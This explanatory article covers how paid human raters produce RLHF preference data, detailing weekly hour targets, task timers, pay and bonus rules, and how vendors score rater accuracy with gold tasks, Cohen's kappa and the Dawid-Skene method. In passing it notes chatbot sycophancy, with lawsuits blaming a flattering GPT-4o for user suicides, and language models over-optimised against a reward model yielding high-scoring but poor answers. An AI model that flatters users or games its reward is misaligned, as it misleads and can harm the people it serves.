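# Quotas and accuracy scores for the human raters behind RLHF, and what they miss in preference data

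## How paid ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as making an answer clear or tactful. People can usually pick the better of two answers when they read them side by side, and RLHF turns many such choices into a number that a computer can optimise.

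For the best-known models, most of the people making these choices are paid. Raters, also called annotators, labellers or trainers, compare, score or correct a model's answers. They typically work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for AI developers. The vendor tracks how much work each rater does and how often the rater's judgements pass a check, which determines the rater's accuracy score. Whether that score reflects the quality of the data depends partly on what happens to a rating after the rater submits it.

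### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, but that alone doesn't make it an assistant. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert gave such a model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore next train the model on example questions with good answers, so that it replies in the expected form. RLHF comes after that, in a sequence of steps that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

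Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The chatbot produces two answers, which Lambert uses to illustrate differences in style. Answer A is warm. It calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick practice run, then rest. Answer B is blunt and says, in effect, "practise, sleep, stop overthinking it". A rater reads both and chooses A. The developer saves the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as one record. Preference data is a large collection of these records.

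The record shows only that this rater judged A better than B, not that A is a good answer. If both are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one, and a model can still learn something from the choice.

Next the developer trains a reward model, which predicts the answers that raters would prefer. It is usually a copy of the language model itself, altered so that it reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

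P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. Early in training, the reward model might give the warm answer 0.2 and the blunt one 0.5. The difference is -0.3, so the formula gives the warm answer, which the rater chose, a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.3)), or about 0.43. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices more probable. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out a version that maximises the logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the records. After more training, the two rewards might be 1.5 and 0.4. The difference is then 1.1, which raises the probability of the rater's choice to 1/(1 + exp(-1.1)), or 0.75.

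The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If 100 raters compared these two answers and 75 chose A, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1. An even split would give a gap of zero. In practice, a pair often gets a single rater, so the reward model's estimate has to draw on similar answers elsewhere in the data. The formula has no term for why a rater chose A, how long the rater spent on it, or whether a careful expert would have agreed.

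Raters take no part in the last step. The developer has the language model write several answers to each of a new set of prompts and scores them with the reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a language model optimized too strongly for its scores can produce high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A setting called τ (tau) determines the weight of the penalty.

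The exact solution to this problem, also given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(reward/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the warm answer and the blunt one. With the gap of 1.1 and τ at 1, the trained model favours the warm answer three to one, the same ratio as the 75 raters to 25. Halving τ raises the ratio to about nine to one. Real training only approximates this solution, but with a light enough penalty, a moderate majority among raters becomes a near-constant habit of the model, whether or not the majority had a good reason.

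### The kinds of rating work

Comparing answers is the standard task because, as Lambert argues, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Raters usually mark their preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. For training, Anthropic still reduced each rating to A or B, so the training data did not distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

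Raters also score single answers, for example from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). Developers can turn these scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

Some of the work involves writing. Fraizer (2025) interviewed Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, about rating for Google in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*. Levario often graded AI responses and rewrote them, and he drafted detailed instructions for use in training. A good rewrite can serve as an example for the model to imitate.

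The newer task is writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to one prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request that a museum curator might make, for five obscure artefacts to put in an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Some items are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others are looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. Rubrics for science questions can weight their items, with up to five points for an essential fact and a point or two off for a common mistake. A language model can then check each new answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. Language models write many rubrics, but developers also pay people to write them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes a woman it calls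 Katya, who joined a project in which several hundred people did this work. One task took hours and involved making up a question that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer, and then listing in detail what made it ideal.

These tasks differ a good deal in what counts as a correct judgement. Anyone can count five artefacts, but it is much less obvious how a rater could be wrong in choosing between the warm answer and the blunt one.

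### From the developer to the rater

Several companies can stand between a developer and its raters. In the case Fraizer described, Google had a contract with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employed about 1,400 raters in the United States. When GlobalLogic could not hire fast enough, it turned to staffing agencies, whose raters earned about two-thirds as much as GlobalLogic's own. An organiser at the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten contractors. Google said that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet".

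An advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles led Katya to Mercor, a San Francisco vendor whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. She joined the project after an interview with an AI system and a background check. Her managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the data was for. Other workers then checked what she produced. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

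Model developers buy preference data from vendors under contract. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth roughly $500,000. The developer and the vendor agree on long written instructions that cover many corner cases, and the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes that the data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. The schedule is short because preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, so the data becomes less useful as the model changes.

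The developer cares whether the data produces a better model. But that result comes weeks after any given choice and reflects a whole batch of work by many raters, so the vendor can't use it to decide which raters to keep. The vendor needs a quicker measure of each rater's work.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside 'Project Lily'*, in which Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, rate the chatbot's replies and write critiques of them. Cox drew on leaked internal documents and a person who does the work. The raters can't see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, noted that they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before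 and where they may live. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in.

Project Lily's raters look for faults that include anthropomorphism, where ChatGPT presents itself as though it were a person, and sycophancy, where it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Sycophancy is a serious matter for OpenAI because several lawsuits partly blame an overly sycophantic earlier model, GPT-4o, for users' suicides. It is also awkward to rate, since the user may well have liked the flattering reply. The rater has to decide whether the warm answer to the panicking presenter is ordinary kindness or mild sycophancy, and two conscientious raters could easily disagree.

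Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to one internal document. Some of them are reviewers, who check other raters' work and write feedback on it. Two of the contractors Cox spoke to worked for Mercor.

### The work in 2026

The workforce has shifted toward skilled, better-paid workers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid workers as a mix of corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and people with new advanced degrees who can't find other work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) likewise covers start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Mercor said about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each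 week, 凤凰网 reported. The vendor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and court Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Developers want experts in large part to write rubrics. Models improved quickly at programming because a computer can check whether code works, which lets them learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so developers have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics as the closest substitute.

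AI models now do much of the rating that people used to do. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by a capable model costs less than a cent. He recommends that teams just starting out try AI feedback first. Leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the mix of human and AI judgements behind their latest models is not public. Some researchers have had good results from sending the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

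Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Noise is random error that tends to cancel out over many ratings, while bias is a repeated error that more ratings do not remove. The claim that human data has low bias looks too generous to human raters, at least as a general claim. Lambert's own book lists biases in human preference data, including a preference for long answers and flattery, and says they can easily pass into the trained model. If the claim does hold, a developer who buys human ratings mainly has to worry about careless ones, and a score that catches carelessness would be very useful.

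Vendors manage raters from day to day by two figures, volume and accuracy, and neither shows any of this. For volume, the vendor sets a target in tasks, hours or minutes per task, often with a timer running. Accuracy is the share of a rater's checked judgements that match those of a reviewer or other raters, or the known answer to a gold task, which is a test item mixed into normal work. At GlobalLogic in early 2025, managers told one team of raters that its workload was going up, and the company expected its content moderators to keep their accuracy at 97%.

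## Weekly targets, task timers and pay rules

Vendors publish little about how much work they expect from raters. Most of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements, help pages about payment, and raters who have talked to journalists or unions. These sources document minimum weekly hours and time limits per task fairly well. Written evidence of a fixed number of tasks per week, which is probably what most people mean by a "quota", is much harder to find.

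### Hours per week

Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* (2026) is an advertisement for contractors who label, rank and refine text for safety, some of it violent or sexual. Cohere, an AI developer, asks them to work at least 16 hours a week but doesn't guarantee that much work. It pays $40 an hour in the United States, including $10 of hazard pay. In *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour for about 10 to 20 hours a week of writing research questions and answers, "without the high pressure typically found in internships or full-time consulting roles". Claru, another vendor, mentions "weekly volume targets" in *RLHF Preference Annotator* (2026) but gives them in hours, typically 20 to 30.

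A minimum number of hours doesn't limit the time for each judgement unless someone also sets a pace, and none of these three advertisements mentions one. A rater who must work 16 hours for Cohere could spend them on 30 comparisons or 300. The closest thing to a published task quota is in Neevo's *Bonus Payments*, a help page that gives 50 valid tasks as an example of what earns a bonus. That threshold is for extra pay on one job and isn't tied to a week.

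Some companies cap hours as well. KQED reported that Google raters at the vendor Appen could work no more than 29 hours a week, which left them ineligible for benefits.

### Minutes per task

A vendor or its client usually sets the pace as an average estimated time (AET), the number of minutes allotted to one task. The vendor can use the AET and the number of tasks to work out how many hours a job will need and what to charge.

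An average task time is useful for budgeting a whole job but works poorly as a limit on each task. Suppose half the comparisons in a job take three minutes and the other half take seven. The AET is correctly five minutes, and a rater who can carry over the time saved on the short ones will finish on schedule. But if the vendor limits every task to five minutes, the rater runs out of time on half of them, the ones with the longest answers or the hardest facts to check.

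Some tasks also expire after a fixed time. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, whoever posts a task can set an "Allotted Time" for which a worker may hold it. The vendor Mindrift pays nothing for a task that expires before the rater submits it, and returns the task to the pool. Mindrift explains that projects have client deadlines and that data loses value once a collection period closes. It advises people to accept a task only when they have time to finish it. Kayatasks, an annotation platform, gives the same rule in *What is an expired task?* and explains that clients use the platform partly for its speed. It discards whatever the worker had done and gives the task to someone else, partly to stop people from hoarding tasks.

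A rater who is 55 minutes into a one-hour task may still have a doubt about one of the answers. Most people would submit at that point, because submitting earns the full amount and another ten minutes of checking earns nothing.

### Pay per task, bonuses and activity scores

Pay rules can push raters to work at a certain speed even when tasks have no timer. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, a 2026 advertisement for search-result raters, lists estimated earnings of $14 an hour. But TELUS Digital pays by the completed task and warns that earnings may vary with quality and productivity. The hourly estimate therefore assumes a certain speed, and slower raters earn less.

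Outlier, another rating platform, shows people the rate for a task before they accept it and later shows them the time spent and the rate applied. This helps them check their pay for timed work. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, however, Outlier workers from five countries said the platform mostly didn't pay for training and meetings. Counting the unpaid hours, one worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. Unpaid preparation gives workers a reason to prepare less, or to work faster on paid tasks to make up the money.

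Bonuses add to this. The vendor micro1 describes two common kinds in a guide to running a rating operation. A linear bonus adds a flat amount for every task, while what micro1 calls an exponential bonus raises the rate as the count goes up. In its example, the first ten tasks earn $5 each and the next ten earn $15 each. The reward for hurrying is greatest late in the period, when the rater is likely to be tired. micro1 advises vendors to be careful with such schemes because they lead to "rushing", and people chasing a top tier may work 18 hours a day and make more mistakes. It says that bonuses based on time may instead cause raters and reviewers to slow down. The company is advertising its own restraint, but it has no obvious reason to invent problems with a tool that it and its competitors could all use.

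Other vendors pay by the hour and track how active workers are during it. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, described a job that mostly involved matching images and writing long prompts for them. The platform required him to install software that tracked his time and scored his productivity, as far as he could tell by mouse movement. If his score fell below 65%, he risked having his access to work restricted. Sitting still for more than a few seconds to read a passage or watch a video lowered the score, so he learned to move the mouse while he read, and he stopped taking tasks that involved much reading. This is one man's account of one platform, and he was not comparing chatbot answers, but raters who do would have the same problem because nearly all of their work is reading.

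### The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey

The main evidence on how often these rules get in the way of good judgement comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July that year and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each.

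The respondents selected themselves. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to fill it in. The union was also campaigning for better pay at GlobalLogic. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and their jobs included content moderation and writing as well as rating AI answers. The percentages describe only these 160 people and can't be used as estimates for raters in general.

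Of the respondents, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of them felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. If everyone answered the question, that is at least 55 people, or just over a third of the sample. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week.

When raters don't have enough time for a task, skipping it may well be their best option, since a missing judgement probably does less harm than a hurried one. But the task then usually goes to another rater with the same time limit. In late 2024, Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood.

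Only 14% of respondents found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Vendors often use automated systems to flag workers who miss a metric, and may suspend those workers until a retest. The study reports that 31% of respondents had been suspended, though its text calls this "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is presumably a mistake. Of those suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, with no formal way to appeal, before a friendly manager got the account restored. The timer is the only standard that raters can always see, so they seem likely to follow it when it conflicts with standards they have to guess at.

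Only one respondent, a GlobalLogic worker in Texas, reported the accuracy demand. The worker said that the company expected 97% accuracy from raters, whose instructions in Google Docs did not cover the range of AI answers they saw each day. Fraizer reported the same figure for GlobalLogic's content moderators, which makes it more believable, but neither account explains what counted as a correct answer.

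The union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), reports near the top that 87% of respondents "are regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". This overstates how common the problem was, because the 87% appears to be everyone except the 13% who answered "never", including people who had the problem about once a month. The share who had it several times a week or more was 46%.

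The interviews are in some ways more informative than the percentages because they describe rules that vendors' help pages confirm. A former Outlier worker described tasks with a one-hour maximum that expired without pay, as Mindrift's and Kayatasks' do. Some tasks gave the worker two hours to make an AI model misbehave and paid nothing if the attempt failed, however skilful it was. The worker also saw projects with a five-minute average where the answer to grade was as long as an essay.

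A Telus worker described checking YouTube videos for rule violations and understood that only the first five minutes on each would be paid, though some videos were up to three hours long. At $14 an hour, the rate that other Telus workers in the study reported, five minutes is worth $1.17. A worker who takes ten minutes to check a video more carefully would then make $7 an hour, which is less than the federal minimum wage.

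Unpaid waiting also gives raters a strong reason to get through as many tasks as possible when work appears. Sixty-six percent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid for that time.

Managers sometimes also treated volume as a remedy for poor scores. A former Outlier worker with business expertise had work marked down by a reviewer who had none. The worker said managers often preferred not to handle an appeal, called it "a numbers game" and advised submitting more good work to raise the average.

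### What fits into five minutes

One interviewee worked on Google projects for Digitive, a subcontractor of GlobalLogic. She checked facts all day with five minutes per task, and said she felt "like a factory worker for knowledge". At that pace, a rater would complete 12 tasks an hour, or 348 tasks in 29 hours, which was both the median paid week in the survey and Appen's old weekly cap.

Suppose each task is a comparison of two 500-word answers. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading both once takes 4.2 minutes. That leaves the rater 50 seconds to read the prompt, look up any doubtful claims and choose one. Claru also wants its raters to explain their assessment in two or three sentences, which could easily use up the 50 seconds.

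In September 2025 The Guardian reported on GlobalLogic raters whose timers had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. Reading the two answers still takes 4.2 minutes, so the time left for checking and deciding fell by 58%, from about 26 minutes to 11. The shortest limit on record for this kind of work dates from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Raters then sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

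| Time per task | Tasks per hour | Tasks in 29 hours | Time left after reading two 500-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 58 | 25.8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 116 | 10.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 348 | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 580 | None (1.2 minutes short) |

The result depends heavily on the length of the answers. Two replies of 150 words each take little more than a minute to read, so five minutes is plenty for most questions of style. We can't tell whether an AET is too short or too long without knowing what the tasks contain, and a vendor that applies one AET to a mixed batch will allow more than enough time for some tasks and too little for others.

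A Google spokesperson quoted by HR Grapevine (2025) said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. Neither company has explained who sets the time limit for each task. If Google or GlobalLogic sets it, the subcontractor that employs a rater may have no power to change it.

### Shrinking targets at Mercor

Skilled raters have much longer time limits, but these shrink too. For *你可能會是下個目標* (2026) ("You may be the next target"), a feature for The Verge, Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people who produce training data, many of them for Mercor. Nearly all said that as projects went on, demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and replaced them with new recruits.

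The clearest numbers come from a retail expert whose job was to write analytics dashboard requests that an AI model would get wrong. Mercor cut its target time per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. That raises the expected output for a 20-hour week from two and a half tasks to nearly six.

The work can get harder as the models improve, so a target time that was fair in the spring may be impossible by the autumn. A linguist on another project had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, each for a question that the model could not answer. By late 2025 he struggled to manage one, because the model now found the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language. The others on his project had the same trouble.

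Katya's first Mercor project ended after two days. She later joined a nearly identical one that paid $8 an hour less and required her to make the model fail as well as write the rubric, in the same number of hours.

Mercor enforces its targets with a program called Insightful, which tracks work to the second. It checks whether people are still working after a few minutes without typing, and time it classes as unproductive can be deducted from their pay. Chris, a television writer, noticed that colleagues would sometimes post in the project's chat that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped this was all right, then be gone the next day. He began turning Insightful off while he read instructions, and he worked unpaid whenever he went over the target. This protects the rater's job but makes the recorded times too short. If Mercor uses those times to set new targets, which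 is plausible but undocumented, raters like Chris are making the next target harder for everyone.

Raters can be under pressure to work fast even without a target. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. A rater who took twice as long on each task would have got fewer of them.

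Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is project-based contract work which can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as the client's needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. That is a fair answer to complaints about projects stopping without notice, but it doesn't address the shrinking target times. Dzieza's interviewees were mostly anonymous and may not be typical, but the retail expert, Chris and Katya described different aspects of rising pressure, and their accounts are consistent.

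### Where the targets come from

Much of the pressure starts with the developer's training schedule. For Llama 2, a well-documented early case, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, used them to improve the reward model and then the chatbot, and had raters compare the improved chatbot's answers in later batches (Touvron et al., *Llama 2*, 2023). A late batch delays the next round of training, and its data is less useful by the time it arrives. Mindrift described the same problem from the vendor's side when it said that data loses value when a collection period closes.

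Dzieza pieced together, from people across the industry, one reason targets get tighter during a project. A developer orders a batch of data, pauses the work to see how the data affects its model, and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task longer, so the estimate the vendor gave the developer is now too low. According to Dzieza, vendors respond by cutting pay or trying to get people to work faster. In a hypothetical example, a vendor might have allowed for five hours of work at $50 an hour, or $250 per task. If the new instructions push the task to seven hours, the vendor can keep to $250 by paying about $36 an hour or by insisting that the task still takes five hours.

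The vendor could ask the developer for more money, but it has little bargaining power. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, their contracts can run to eight figures, and they shop around. Former managers at data companies told Dzieza that vendors tend to treat raters well at first and get worse as they compete for these contracts. A Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of all Google rating projects warned the team at a meeting to "get your times down or you won't have a job", because the company had not yet won the project.

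Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in *Making Data Work Count*, a study of two outsourcing centres in India where people label data for AI. Managers there counted nearly everything, including tasks, working time and quality, which strengthened clients' authority over how the work was done and left workers less discretion. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said in an interview that AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite that when raters didn't know something, they had instructions to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, and finish in five minutes. He said the company did not want them to spend an hour on independent research because it wanted as many data points as possible.

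## How a rater's accuracy score is calculated

Counting data points is easy, and a vendor's software does it automatically. To score accuracy, someone also has to decide what the right answers were. The arithmetic is simple:

accuracy = checked judgements that match the reference answer / all checked judgements

A rater whose answers match the reference answers on 36 of 40 checked tasks scores 90%. The reference answer may come from a gold task, other raters, a reviewer, or a manager who audits a sample of finished work. The same rater could easily get a different score under each method, so GlobalLogic's demand for 97% is hard to interpret without knowing which one the company used.

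### Gold tasks

On the platform of Appen, the vendor that once supplied Google's raters, each job's owner creates the gold tasks. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* explains that the owner picks ordinary items from the dataset and enters the correct answer to each, with a reason. The owner also sets the minimum accuracy and how often gold tasks appear. Raters who get one wrong normally see the answer and the reason, so gold tasks also train them. The owner can hide the answers to stop raters from sharing them, in which case raters don't know they have been tested.

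Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold tasks per job. Each rater sees a gold task only once, so the number of gold tasks limits how much work a rater can do, unless the job's owner lets raters continue without being tested. If a job has 100 gold tasks and one in every ten tasks is gold, a rater would have to stop after 900 normal tasks.

Raters often have to pass a quiz of only gold tasks before they can start. According to Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, those who fail are not paid and can never work on that job. In Appen's example the quiz has five questions. If the job's owner set the minimum accuracy at 90%, a rater who is right nine times out of ten would fail that quiz 41% of the time. Raters who pass but later drop below the minimum are also removed from the job, and Appen has other people redo all their work, including the correct answers.

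A form with several questions can lower a rater's score. Many rating forms have several questions about one answer, such as whether it is true and whether it follows the instructions. Appen marks the whole gold task wrong if the rater misses any of the questions it tests. If a gold task tests five questions, a rater who gets each one right 97% of the time will get all five right only 86% of the time, assuming the mistakes are unrelated. Appen advises owners of long forms to test only some of the questions in each gold task, which reduces this effect.

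Scale AI, the vendor behind the Outlier platform, calls its hidden gold tasks "evaluation tasks". Its *Production Workflow* recommends creating at least 30 before a project starts and adding new ones every week, so that raters don't learn to recognise them. The system automatically removes anyone who falls below the threshold. Scale AI wrote this advice for data labelling in general, and one of its examples is finding number plates in night-time photographs. Whether a photograph contains a number plate has a definite answer, so it is much easier to test than a preference.

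### Choosing the gold answers

Suppose a vendor made a gold task out of the warm and blunt answers to the panicking presenter, and marked the warm one correct. If 75% of careful raters prefer the warm answer, a careful rater will fail this test a quarter of the time, and a coin-flipper will pass it half the time. If careful raters split evenly, the test can't distinguish them from the coin-flipper.

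For this reason, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold tasks for preference data should have highly certain answers and also look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred. To find candidates, they run an existing reward model over the unrated pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove the bad ones. Among the 10% of pairs the reward model was most confident about, it matched the human choice over 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they tried.

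They then tested the idea on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Some of the tests were realistic gold tasks and others were plain instructions such as "Please select the first option". Raters who passed every test were more accurate on the remaining pairs than raters who failed at least one, and the gap was wider for the realistic gold tasks. This is decent evidence that clear-cut gold tasks catch people who aren't paying attention. But once a vendor removes those people, nearly everyone left will get the clear-cut pairs right, so the score will barely separate good raters from mediocre ones. And if the reward model used to choose the pairs favours long answers, the longer answer will be correct in most of the gold tasks, and a rater who always picks it will do well.

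Vendors disagree on how hard gold tasks should be. Appen wants them easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions. Scale AI wants them harder than normal work, and its *Rapid Quality* puts the average accuracy of a healthy project at about 70–80%. An average near 90% may mean the tasks are too easy. A rater who scores 75% on one of these projects may well be better than one who scores 97% elsewhere.

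Appen allows for some difference of opinion by letting a gold task have several correct answers. Its example is a tweet that one person reads as slightly positive and another as highly positive. The owner of a preference job could similarly accept both "A is better" and "A is much better".

Scoring raters against gold answers treats the job owner's answer as the correct one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this makes sense if the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. It makes little sense if raters are supposed to represent the public, because a rater who disagrees with the designers may be representing the public's view. Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which said in 2022 that it was training the model on its own researchers' preferences and used 75% agreement with those researchers as a soft cut-off when choosing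 raters. Anthropic's RLHF team that year let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, apart from banning a few whose work was very poor.

### Agreement with other raters

When a pair has no predetermined answer, a vendor can give it to several raters and treat the majority's choice as correct. This method can only check judgements on pairs that the vendor pays to have rated more than once. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) interviewed people who commission this kind of work, and some of them rejected submissions that didn't match the majority. Claru's job advertisement *AI Prompt Quality Rater* (2026) describes a milder approach. Raters are expected to keep their agreement above "0.75 kappa", and they discuss disagreements with a senior evaluator in bi-weekly sessions and adjust how they score.

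Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each option. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks the longer answer 70% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick the longer answer on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both pick the shorter one on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58), or about 0.52. To reach Claru's 0.75, they would have to agree on almost 90% of pairs.

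Kappa also depends on how the analyst records the choices. The calculation above records each choice as "longer" or "shorter", but preference data normally records "A" or "B". If the longer answer is equally likely to appear as either, each rater picks A about half the time, chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.60. The raters' choices are the same, but the higher figure counts some of their shared taste for long answers as agreement about quality.

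Kappa can also be very low when one option dominates. If both raters picked the longer answer 90% of the time and agreed on 80% of pairs, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be slightly negative. A fixed threshold such as 0.75 is therefore much harder to reach on some batches than on others.

### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless rater the same weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses a similar problem in medical records, where observers sometimes record different things about the same patient. Its method estimates each observer's error rate even when nobody knows the true answer.

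Applied to preference data, the method can start from a rough guess at the better answer in each pair, such as the majority's choice. From these guesses it works out a table of errors for each rater, showing for example how often the rater picked A when B was probably better. It then recalculates the probable answer to every pair, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors. The new answers produce new error tables, and the two steps alternate until the numbers settle. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a free software version, calls these the E-step and the M-step. The probability that k is the true answer to a pair is proportional to

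π_k × e_1[k, y_1] × e_2[k, y_2] × ...

where π_k is the overall share of pairs whose true answer is k, y_1 is the first rater's choice, and e_1[k, y_1] is how often that rater makes this choice when k is true.

Say three raters have estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The 90% rater picks A and the others pick B. If A and B are equally common as true answers, the π terms cancel, leaving a product of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B. A therefore has an 80% probability of being the better answer, although B won the vote two to one.

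Vendors can use the error tables to score raters without writing gold tasks. *Deep Learning from Crowds* credits Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010) with turning each table into a single quality score, so that a requester can drop the worst workers. It also mentions a 2009 extension by Whitehill and colleagues that allows for the difficulty of each item. Without that adjustment, a rater who happens to get hard pairs will unfairly look worse than one who gets easy ones.

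Dawid-Skene needs several ratings of the same pair, and preference data often has only one. It also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If two raters out of three favour long answers, they will often agree, and the method will tend to rate them as reliable and mark down the third, who may have been checking the facts. Gold answers can reduce this problem by giving the method a better starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, started it from 400 human answers. The score then depends partly on whoever wrote the gold answers.

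### Reviewers and audits

Scale AI's *Add Review Levels*, an older help page, describes a system in which a reviewer accepts, rejects or fixes every task. Rejected tasks go back to raters for another attempt. A rater's accuracy score can then be the share of their tasks that reviewers accept, though the vendor has to decide whether a small fix counts as a failure.

Scale AI lets the same person both rate and review, so the answer counted as correct may be just another rater's opinion. For example, a reviewer with no business expertise marked down an Outlier worker who had it.

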